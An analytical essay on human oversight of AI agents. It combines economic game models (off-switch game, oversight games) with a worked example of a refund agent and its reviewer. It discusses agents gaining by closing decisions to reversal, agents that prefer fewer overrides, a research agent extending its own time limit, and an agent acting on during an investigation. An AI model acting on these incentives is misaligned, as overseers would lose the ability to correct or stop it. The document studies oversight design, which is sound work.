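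Almog tested whether people also reject good advice because of how taking it would look to others. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. They first gave their own answer and could then change it. The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would be invited to repeat it for $20, based partly on an evaluation by a human resources specialist.

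Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Making switching visible to her reduced it from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers didn't become better at choosing when to follow the AI. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those were no more accurate.

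The experiment gave workers little reason to worry about appearances. They knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate each person would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator also knew about their good record on the platform made no difference. Almog's evidence suggests that they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. When he let workers choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise, the share who chose such confidence more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI.

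Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid each of them according to how accurate the worker he paired them with went on to be. On average, following the AI three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one more answer wrong.

A reviewer whose manager can see how often she lets the agent's decisions stand may likewise overrule it to show that she is thinking for herself. This is an inference from Almog's results, because his workers took advice rather than reversing decisions. Suppose she overrules an extra 5% of claims for this reason. If the agent's bias is 0.1 and her typical error is 0.2, each of these overrides costs the retailer £1.20. With 1,000 claims a day, that comes to £60 a day.

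A reviewer may also disagree with the principal about the right decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* examines this with the human, rather than the AI, as the agent in the economists' sense. An algorithm makes a public prediction, and its designer then either acts on it or hands the decision to a human who has private information but somewhat different preferences. One of the paper's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the highest risk scores automatically trigger an investigation and a social worker decides the other cases. A social worker who finds investigations burdensome may order too few.

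The paper proves that if the human's preferences differ at all from the designer's, and his information is never conclusive, letting him decide makes the outcome worse after some predictions. Suppose the algorithm predicts a 70% chance that a claim is genuine. The retailer wants to pay any claim that is more likely genuine than not, but a cautious member of staff pays only if the chance is at least 70%. He also has a clue that is right 60% of the time. If the clue is favourable, the chance rises to 78% and he pays. If it is unfavourable, the chance falls to 61% and he refuses, although the retailer would still pay. He makes the right decision 60% of the time, compared with 70% if every such claim were paid.

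A more informative algorithm can also do harm, even if the designer chooses well between acting on its prediction and handing the decision to a person. Suppose half of claims are genuine and the same cautious employee now has a clue that is right 80% of the time, which he follows when there is no algorithm.

The retailer then introduces an algorithm that is right 65% of the time. When it predicts that a claim is false, a favourable clue raises the chance that the claim is genuine to only 68%, short of the 70% he requires. He therefore refuses all these claims and is right about 65% of them. On the others, he still follows his clue and is right 80% of the time. His overall accuracy falls to 72.5% because the algorithm leads him to ignore his own, more accurate clues.

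The paper treats a legal requirement for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as a rule that the human must always decide, but Article 14 requires less than that. The result does apply to a reviewer who can always overrule and always does what she thinks best. An evidence gate or a narrower power to override would prevent some of the harm if the principal can identify the cases where the reviewer's preferences matter.

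### What an override rate can show

Organisations often record how many decisions their reviewers reverse, but have no equally simple measure of how many of those reversals were right. The table shows that the first number is a poor guide to the second. In each row where the reviewer reads claims, she reaches a view on 49% of them.

| Agent | Reviewer | Share of decisions she overrules | Retailer's loss |
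|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays the right refund | Accurate, practises fresh review | 0% | 0 |
| Overpays by 0.3 | Approves everything | 0% | 0.0900 |
| Would overpay by 0.3, but keeps to 0.09 | Accurate, has a tolerance of 0.09 | 0% | 0.0081 |
| Overpays by 0.3 | Accurate, practises fresh review | 49% | 0.0459 |
| Always pays the right refund | Typical error of 0.2, practises fresh review | 49% | 0.0196 |

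Neither the lack of overrides in the first three rows nor a high override rate shows how large the loss is. In the last row, she reverses nearly half of the agent's decisions, and every one of those decisions was correct.

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret too, because the agent may respond to the reviewer. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz studies this problem in the US courts, which have several times changed how much they defer to government agencies. In his model, an agency chooses how boldly to interpret a law, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge accepts interpretations up to some level of boldness. The agency likes bold interpretations but gains nothing from one that a court rejects.

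If judges' limits on how bold an interpretation they will accept are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agency does best with a boldness of 0.5 and wins half its cases. If every judge then defers by accepting interpretations up to 0.2 bolder than before, an agency that stays at 0.5 wins 70% of cases. But it does better by raising its boldness to 0.6 and winning 60%. Its win rate rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20 because it uses the rest of the judges' deference to get more of what it wants. An AI agent that learned from past reviews could also become bolder when its reviewer became more tolerant.

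Deference can also change which cases reach a reviewer. If people expect courts to defer, they may challenge only an agency's bolder interpretations, and the agency then wins a smaller share of cases. Stiglitz argues that this is a smaller problem in disputes with government than in private lawsuits, because important regulations are relatively few and opponents challenge most of them. He cites an internal audit at the US Environmental Protection Agency that found 80% of its rules were challenged.

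Refund claims are at the other extreme. There are 1,000 a day, and most customers accept what they get. If the reviewer looks only at claims that customers complain about, she will hardly ever see an overpayment, because customers who receive too much don't complain. An agent could therefore overpay every claim by 0.3 and still have an excellent record.

Stiglitz used language models to analyse about 500,000 published decisions by the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875. Around 28,000 of them involved a government agency's interpretation of a law. He found no consistent link between how deferential the legal rules were and how often agencies won. Win rates changed little after the *Chevron* decision of 1984, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

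This could mean that agencies adapted, but Stiglitz thinks it more likely that the rules had little effect on judges. In his model, adaptation reduces the change in win rates but doesn't eliminate it. He suggests that courts defer in most cases because they lack the time to decide them from scratch, and that judges can usually find a way around the rule in the few cases they care about. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because each change in the law applied to every court at once, leaving no unaffected courts for comparison. If he is right, the retailer may learn more about when its reviewer actually defers from the length of her queue than from its written policy.

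Planted errors test more directly whether a reviewer is passive. A reviewer who detects 49% of errors has only about a 3% chance of missing five planted ones in a row. But planted errors reveal only missed overrides. To find wrongful overrides, the retailer also has to plant decisions that it knows are correct, or have someone else carefully re-examine a random sample of the decisions she reversed.

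Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest other warning signs. A reviewer may be losing attention if she spends less time on each decision without approving fewer of them, spends no longer on complicated cases, or stops asking for further evidence when the stakes rise. They also treat a falling rate of disagreement as a sign of growing acquiescence, but this is weak evidence by itself because reviewers also disagree less when the agent improves.

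Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may work to improve the measure instead of the decisions. Almog's experiment shows how this could happen. A reviewer who knows that her manager worries about low override rates can easily raise hers without making better decisions.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument develops what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

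Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links prolonged use of AI systems to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill. They also describe a study in which experienced programmers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

Training could make the problem worse. If a company trains its agent on reviewers' approvals, a tired reviewer who approves anything that reads well will reward confident, simplified summaries. The next version of the agent will produce more of them, making problems harder for reviewers to notice. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as evidence that a decision was right.

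In the refund example, a worn-down reviewer would reach a view less often and make larger errors when she did. Suppose an accurate reviewer's detection rate falls from 49% to 30% and her typical error grows to 0.2. For an agent with a bias of 0.3, the loss rises from 0.0459 to 0.075, and the highest authorisation cost worth paying falls from about £1.50 a claim to 33p. A trial in the reviewer's first month would not show this decline.

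The evidence for lasting harm is still limited. Some of it is people's own reports of losing concentration, and an often-cited study of brain activity tested people who wrote essays with a language model, not people who supervised an agent. Mitchell and colleagues are also mainly concerned with users who rely on an agent for their own work while overseeing it. The argument applies more strongly to mass approval than to careful audits of a few cases, because working out the right refund from photographs and tracking data exercises the skill a reviewer needs, and clicking through a queue of drafts doesn't.

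Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine only returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They think clearer explanations and better logs help but won't solve the problem, because using them takes the same attention that overseeing an agent wears down.

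Another objection is that better-aligned agents will not need much oversight. The refund example partly supports this, because a reviewer with a typical error of 0.2 does more harm than good once the agent's bias is below 0.2. But the retailer must first know that the bias is that small, and it can't learn this from a tired reviewer's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, approval from people who no longer check carefully is a poor guide to whether a system is well aligned.

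Some of their remedies change how each review works. A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the agent's, which prevents her from simply adjusting its figure. The agent's software can also prompt her to state what assumption her approval depends on, or show her related actions together instead of interrupting her for each one. Other remedies change the job, such as breaks, shifts, moving people between tasks, and keeping review separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's decisions stand. Passi and Singh add that organisations should not make people responsible for oversight without giving them the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

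These measures have drawbacks. Recording an answer first means working out each claim from scratch, which may be feasible for 50 claims a day but not for 1,000. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals from earlier research on automation and call for experiments on how well these work with AI agents.

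They also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the retailer's case, this would preserve the reviewer's skill and help measure her accuracy. If she settles 30 old claims a month unaided, and a specialist then works out the right refund for each, the retailer can estimate her typical error and compare it with the agent's on the same claims. It would then know whether her overrides were likely to improve the agent's decisions.

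## Whether the agent gains by leaving its decision open to reversal

An accurate reviewer improves the agent's decisions only if her overrides take effect. So far they always have: whenever the reviewer found the right refund, the customer got it. But an agent that acts without asking may influence which of its decisions she can still reverse, so the principal needs to know whether the agent gains or loses by leaving them open. (The refund figures in this section, and the example of an action worth 10 or −10, are illustrations worked out here, not published results.)

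### Why an uncertain agent gains from waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her. She knows, but she can't write down her preferences fully enough for anyone to program them into the robot.

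Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human's decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 6 on average. This is 4 more than acting at once because she prevents an average loss of 4.

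Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

The robot gains from a human override only because the override is evidence that the action is bad. If a power cut stopped the robot at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, because the power cut would be as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

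In this game the human decides before anything happens, as under prior approval. Under reversible authority, leaving the decision open is worth 2 + 4*q* to the agent if the reviewer checks a share *q* of decisions, never errs and can undo an action completely. This is 3.96 if she checks 49% of decisions but only 2.2 if she checks 5%. At 5%, the agent would prefer making the decision final if keeping the decision reversible lowered its payoff by 0.3, for example by annoying a customer whose money is on hold.

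### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human errs at the same rate, *e*, on good and bad actions. She blocks a share *e* of the good actions and allows a share *e* of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 40%.

That figure is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only for a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would. The table shows how much the human's accuracy matters as the robot becomes more confident. The last column assumes that asking lowers the payoff by 0.5.

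| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Wait if her error rate is below | The same, if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% | 35% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% | 15% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% | never |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% | never |

Few of the reviewers described so far would meet the standard in the lower rows. An agent can therefore share the principal's aims completely, judge its reviewer correctly and still serve the principal better by acting without waiting for review.

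Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Their formal model of human error makes a stronger case for waiting for the human's decision than a constant error rate would. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which may not hold for tired reviewers. Under their formula, a human who chose wrongly 40% of the time when the stakes were 10 would do so less than 2% of the time when they were 100.

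For this kind of human, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the gain from waiting is:

σ² × *R* − |μ| × *P*

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs, and *P* is the probability that the human overrules its best guess. *R* is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on the action's value, and it grows with both the robot's uncertainty and the human's responsiveness. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides came at random.

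In Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can have any beliefs and the human any pattern of errors. They treat a human who sometimes errs as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers:

- *g*, the probability that the action is good
- *G*, its average value if it is good
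- *L*, the average loss if it is bad
- *m*, the chance that the human stops a good action
- *n*, the chance that she allows a bad one

Waiting is worth *g*(1 − *m*)*G* − (1 − *g*)*nL*. It is better than acting at once if:

(1 − *g*)(1 − *n*)*L* > *gmG*

In words, the harm the human prevents must exceed the benefit she blocks. (The printed theorem confuses the chance that she allows a bad action with the chance that she stops it. The formula here follows the proof.)

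If the human never stops a good action, *m* is zero and waiting can't be worse than acting, however many bad actions she allows. In the earlier example, waiting for a human who misses 80% of bad actions is still worth 2.8. But waiting for one who catches every bad action and also stops 70% of the good ones is worth only 1.8, so the robot would do better to act.

A well-meaning agent's reason to avoid review is therefore the risk of wrongful overrides. In Ali's experiment, reviewers with broad powers spoiled many correct decisions. An agent that wanted the best outcome and was usually right would have had good reason to keep its decisions from them. An evidence gate that blocked those overrides would remove that reason, at least if keeping decisions open had no other drawback.

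Making an agent less sure of itself would also make it more willing to wait, but can make it less useful. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and its developer programs it to believe that it is right only 60% of the time. It will then wait for a human who errs 30% of the time, even though waiting is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that artificial doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

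### A refund agent with its own preferences

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which has the same goal as the human, the refund agent has a bias of 0.3. It also already knows the right refund, so it can only lose by leaving its decisions open to reversal. Under fresh review with a detection rate of 49%, it loses 0.0441 per claim.

A less well-informed agent may gain from review even if it is somewhat biased. Suppose it estimates the right refund with a typical error of *s* and pays its estimate plus *b*, while the reviewer's own estimate has an error with variance *v*. If its decision stands, the agent's average loss is *s*². If she overrules it, the agent's loss is *b*² + *v*. The agent therefore gains from an override when:

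*v* < *s*² − *b*²

The retailer loses *s*² + *b*² if the decision stands and *v* if the reviewer overrules it, so it gains from an override when *v* < *s*² + *b*². If the reviewer's variance *v* lies between *s*² − *b*² and *s*² + *b*², the retailer gains from an override but the agent loses. For example, if the agent has a typical error of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, and the reviewer's typical error is also 0.2, each override reduces the retailer's average loss from 0.05 to 0.04 but raises the agent's from 0.04 to 0.05.

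An agent can therefore gain from review without being perfectly aligned. However, the same bias becomes more of a problem as the agent gets better at its job. Once the agent's typical error is no larger than its bias, it gains nothing from even a perfect reviewer.

### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI assistant still want the same outcome, and the human is still rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

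In one of their examples, an assistant has code that is supposed to delete files from the user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is "legacy" or "modern". All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them, where not running it is worth zero.

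| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average result is 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the user's decision only when the code is modern. Running legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0, which gains 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which gains 5. The average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, so an assistant that shares the user's aims should sometimes act without asking her.

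If the assistant could also tell the user which kind of code it had, she could make the right choice every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make all the decisions. A refund agent therefore has more reason to defer to its reviewer if it sends her the photographs and tracking data along with its decision than if it sends only a figure.

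Giving the human more information doesn't always have this effect. In a second example, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When the user sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2, the assistant should always wait for her decision, and she should agree only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. The assistant should defer to her less if she can see the full version number, running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. She then stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two versions, which raises the average payoff to 1.33.

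This is because the user can learn from the assistant's decision to wait. In the second arrangement, she can infer from it that the code is of type B. Her extra knowledge makes that inference more useful, but she can make it only if the assistant doesn't wait in the other cases. Partial communication can also lead the assistant to wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message changes its best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting.

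These results concern how often the assistant waits, and the user is better off in both examples. Garber and colleagues prove that more information or communication never makes things worse if both sides respond to it in the best way, but they also show that it can if the user doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. They see a reason for concern even when the shared payoff rises, because a model's payoff may leave out things people care about. A user who values being able to step in for its own sake would have to weigh that against the higher average payoff.

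### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if human feedback costs nothing. In the first example of this section, a human who never errs is worth consulting at any cost below 4. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, the limit is 0.1. A cost that would barely affect an unsure agent may therefore stop a very confident one from asking.

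It also matters whether the agent's penalty for asking matches the value of the human's time. Suppose the agent is 95% sure, so that asking prevents an average loss of 0.5, and answering takes human time worth 0.2. The human would want it to ask, but if training penalises the agent 0.6 for every question, it will act without asking and leave her 0.3 worse off on average. Developers who penalise questions to make an agent less annoying could cause this loss without noticing.

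*The Oversight Game* includes such costs and extends the interaction over many steps. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses to "play" (act on its own) or to "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or to "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or stop the agent |

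The model lets the human intervene only if the agent asks, because it is meant for settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. Safety therefore depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask.

The first theorem relies on two assumptions. One is that the game is a potential game, meaning that a single shared measure, the potential, captures everything that either side can gain by changing its own behaviour. Each side's total payoff is the potential plus a private amount that only the other side's behaviour can affect. The second assumption, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's private amount doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so she gets no separate benefit from being consulted.

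Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation. Its payoff is the potential plus a private amount that the switch can't change, so the potential must have risen. The human's payoff is the same potential plus her own private amount, which hasn't fallen, so she can't be worse off. The theorem is therefore that any extra autonomy that benefits the agent does the human no harm. An extension covers a series of such changes, if each one benefits the agent.

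The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The conclusion is then unsurprising, because anything that raises one payoff raises the other by the same amount. The theorem also covers some cases in which the rewards differ, including one where the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down.

That guarantee doesn't cover the refund agent with a bias of 0.3. If that agent could stop a reviewer with a detection rate of 49% from reversing its decisions, it would gain 0.0441 per claim and the retailer would lose the same amount. *The Oversight Game* gives a weaker guarantee for rewards that are nearly identical. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward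 relative to the present one. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards could add up to a large loss.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward with a penalty for each unsafe action and a small penalty for each question and each act of oversight. If the agent and the human have any way to avoid every unsafe action, they have a way to do it with the least possible oversight. Neither can then reduce the oversight penalty by changing their own behaviour, unless the change makes an unsafe action possible. Most of this follows from the definition, since the theorem picks out the safe arrangement with the least oversight. The designer still has the hard task of specifying in advance which actions are unsafe.

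The theorem also does not ensure that the two sides will find the safe arrangement. In one experiment, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the human always trusts the agent, asking adds 0.1 to the agent's penalty without changing the outcome. If the agent never asks, overseeing does the same to the human's penalty. Neither gains by changing alone, so they could remain stuck in an unsafe pattern, even though they could escape it together for a combined penalty of 0.2.

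In an experiment on a simulated grid, the learners found safe patterns of behaviour. The agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers placed lava across it. The human player could only choose at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Both sides intervened about half the time at first and 28% of the time at the end.

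The more realistic experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles email, payments or smart locks on vague instructions. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with about 30 billion parameters. The two models were trained separately, with the same reward, on 114 of the scenarios and tested on the other 30.

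| | At risky steps | At safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The average test reward over ten training runs rose from about −20 to 8.4, so the models had clearly learned when to involve each other. But the researchers had decided beforehand which steps were risky, and whenever the agent asked and the other model oversaw, the resulting step was always safe. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate when oversight works. It doesn't show whether a person would oversee as reliably or correct the agent as well. The agent also learned to ask because of a penalty in its training, not because it was unsure what people want.

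### A warning that the human ignores

An agent may know that an action is dangerous and still gain nothing by asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can happen when only the human knows her priorities and only the agent knows how good its proposal is. The two again share a reward. The agent chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

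In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket is giving way. Going ahead would be worth −840 to the operator, compared with 430 if the shelf were sound. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. By her estimate, the action is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. She would want to oversee only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

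If she doesn't treat a question as a warning, she will trust the robot even when it asks. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking. The stack falls, even though the robot knew it would and both of them wanted to avoid it.

The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the action, however unlikely she thought a hazard was beforehand. The robot is still unsure about her priorities, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would want to stop the action. Even so, asking prevents an average loss of 420 at a cost of 100, and would be worthwhile at any chance above 12%.

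Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from the accidents how to oversee the robot. The robot could also keep asking until she realises what its questions mean. Tong assumes that this takes one round, in which the robot is worse off for asking a question that has no effect. Asking whenever there is a hazard is then better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop is above 12%/γ, where γ is again the weight on the next round. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong doesn't claim that this is the robot's best policy.

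The robot's warning works because it is rare. If a refund agent asked about every claim, its reviewer would learn nothing from being asked, and she might approve the dangerous claims along with the rest. Anthropic's account of approval fatigue among Claude Code users suggests this is a practical problem. A principal can therefore have good reason to penalise an agent for each question, though too large a penalty will stop it from asking when it should.

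### An agent that regards its goal as settled

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason, for almost any goal, to prefer that people be less likely to override it. This is consistent with the off-switch result, which concerns an agent that is unsure of its objective. Clark accepts that such an agent would prefer to defer, provided that it is well calibrated and the human is rational enough.

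The first example in this section can show both a gain and a loss from waiting. An agent that is 60% sure that the action is good gains 3.5 by waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. An agent that is certain loses 0.5 by waiting for the same human, because in its view any override would be a mistake. The results differ because an override would change the first agent's mind but not the second's.

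An agent may also have reason to wait when it has no doubt about values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent may know exactly what a human wants and still lack a fact that she has. A refund agent could be sure of the retailer's policy but wrong about the kettle. Clark's argument therefore requires the agent to be confident in its competence as well as its goal.

The uncertainty argument weakens over the long run, because an agent that learns from its reviewer becomes surer of what she wants and has less reason to wait after each correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the human is the agent's only source of information about its objective. If the agent could learn as much from past records, it would need her less. An experienced agent would do little harm by acting alone if it had learned the right objective, but it would have just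 as little reason to wait if it had confidently learned the wrong one.

Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty. Wängberg and colleagues mention designing agents that are indifferent to being shut down, that prefer it, or that can't learn that it might happen. An indifferent agent has no reason either to resist an override or to keep one possible.

These arguments are not enough to predict what a particular agent will do. The incentive may be tiny, and an agent may not act on it. An agent can also exceed its limits without having any view about supervision. In Passi and Singh's example, the research agent that tried to extend its own time limit may only have been trying to finish its experiments.

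### What this does to the authorisation condition

In the condition for authorisation, the detection rate *q* has so far depended only on the reviewer. If the agent can influence which decisions she is able to reverse, *q* is partly the agent's choice. Let *a* be the share of decisions that it leaves open. If these are a representative sample, the condition becomes:

(1 − *aq*)*b*² + *k* < 1/12

Making half the decisions irreversible therefore harms the retailer as much as having overrides that undo only half of each loss. With a bias of 0.3 and a detection rate of 49%, the retailer can again afford only 62p a claim for authorisation.

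The sample probably won't be representative, because the agent gains most by closing off the decisions that the reviewer would change most. The agent whose bias is 0.1 with polite customers and 0.4 with angry ones, in equal numbers, gains an average of 0.0049 by closing off a decision about a polite customer and 0.0784 by closing off one about an angry customer. If closing off a decision also causes the agent a loss between those amounts, it will close off only the angry customers' refund decisions.

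| Decisions the agent leaves open | Retailer's loss | Authorise if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.0434 | 0.0400 |
| Only those for angry customers | 0.0458 | 0.0375 |
| Only those for polite customers | 0.0826 | 0.0008 |

The reviewer can reverse the same number of decisions in the last two rows, but authorisation is almost worthless only in the last. In that case, her records would also mislead the retailer, because they would show only overpayments of 0.1 and might make the agent look well aligned.

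In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the agent could keep acting for 2.5 hours after a person began investigating its behaviour. A refund agent that worked around the clock would settle about 104 claims in that time. If it had a bias of 0.3 and nobody could stop it, those claims would cost the retailer about £375. We can't infer from the length of such a gap whether an agent wanted it, but the retailer loses the money either way.

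A penalty for closing a decision to reversal would deter the agent only if the retailer noticed often enough. The agent with a constant bias of 0.3 gains 0.0441 each time it does this, so if the retailer notices one case in five, the penalty has to be at least about 0.22, five times the gain. Taking the choice away from the agent is simpler. The retailer can have its payment system set how long every refund stays reversible, and can draw claims for review at random from the payment records instead of relying on the agent to send them. The reviewer would then see those claims as well as any the agent asks about.

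## Which decisions to authorise

Even if every refund stays reversible and the retailer chooses claims for review at random, it doesn't have to give the agent authority over all of them. It can authorise the agent for some kinds of claim and keep the rest, in line with Herrmann and colleagues' finding that an agent unfit to make every decision may still be fit to make some. (The refund figures in this section are illustrations worked out here, not published results.)

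### Applying the condition class by class

Suppose the retailer sorts its claims into three equally common classes, each with a different agent bias. In every class, the right refund is equally likely to be anywhere from nothing to the full price, the reviewer's detection rate is 49%, and authorisation costs 0.05, or £2 a claim.

The margins in the table show how much authorisation reduces the retailer's loss, before subtracting the 0.05 cost of authorisation. A class of decisions is therefore worth authorising if its margin is above 0.05. The best tolerance is the smallest one that restrains the agent, which at this detection rate is 30% of the agent's bias.

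| Class of claim | Bias *b* | Margin under fresh review | Authorise? | Best tolerance | Margin with that tolerance | Authorise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 0.1 | 0.078 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.082 | Yes |
| Damaged goods | 0.3 | 0.037 | No | 0.09 | 0.075 | Yes |
| Poor service | 0.5 | −0.044 | No | 0.15 | 0.061 | Yes |

The retailer should authorise the agent only for late parcels under fresh review, but for all three classes if it uses the best tolerance for each. It therefore needs to choose the scope of the agent's authority and the deference rule together. If it fixed the scope first, assuming fresh review, it would exclude two classes that a tolerance would make worthwhile. It might then see little point in a tolerance, which adds only 0.004 to the margin on late parcels.

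If the retailer uses one tolerance for every class, the choice of which classes to authorise changes again. A tolerance of 0.15 makes all three worth authorising, but the retailer gains more by setting it at 0.09 and deciding the poor-service claims itself. For one claim of each class, the total gain after the authorisation cost is £1.80 at 0.15 and £2.02 at 0.09. Separate tolerances would raise the gain to £2.74, compared with £1.13 under fresh review.

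If the retailer had to authorise the agent for everything or nothing, the average margin under fresh review would be 0.024. The retailer would reject the agent and lose the gain on late parcels.

The retailer should sort claims by facts the agent can't change, such as which box the customer ticked on the form. Otherwise, an agent with authority only over late parcels could label a poor-service complaint as a late parcel and settle it. The retailer should also separate claims by how much of the loss a reversal would recover, since irreversible harm reduces the margin.

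### Automating only the confident cases

A retailer could also divide claims by how sure the AI is about each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to do this for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true.

The AI gives a probability *x* that the statement is true. The probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* answers correctly. If *V*(*x*) is at least as large as the AI's own chance of being right, the person should decide. Otherwise, the AI should decide.

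To apply this rule, the designer only needs to show people the AI's figures and count their correct answers. Skill, overconfidence and laziness all affect *V*(*x*), but the designer doesn't need a theory of how people reason.

The shape of *V* also determines how much to tell people. Suppose the designer replaces two different figures with their average. If *V* is convex, people are never more accurate with the average than with the exact figures, so the designer should show the exact figures.

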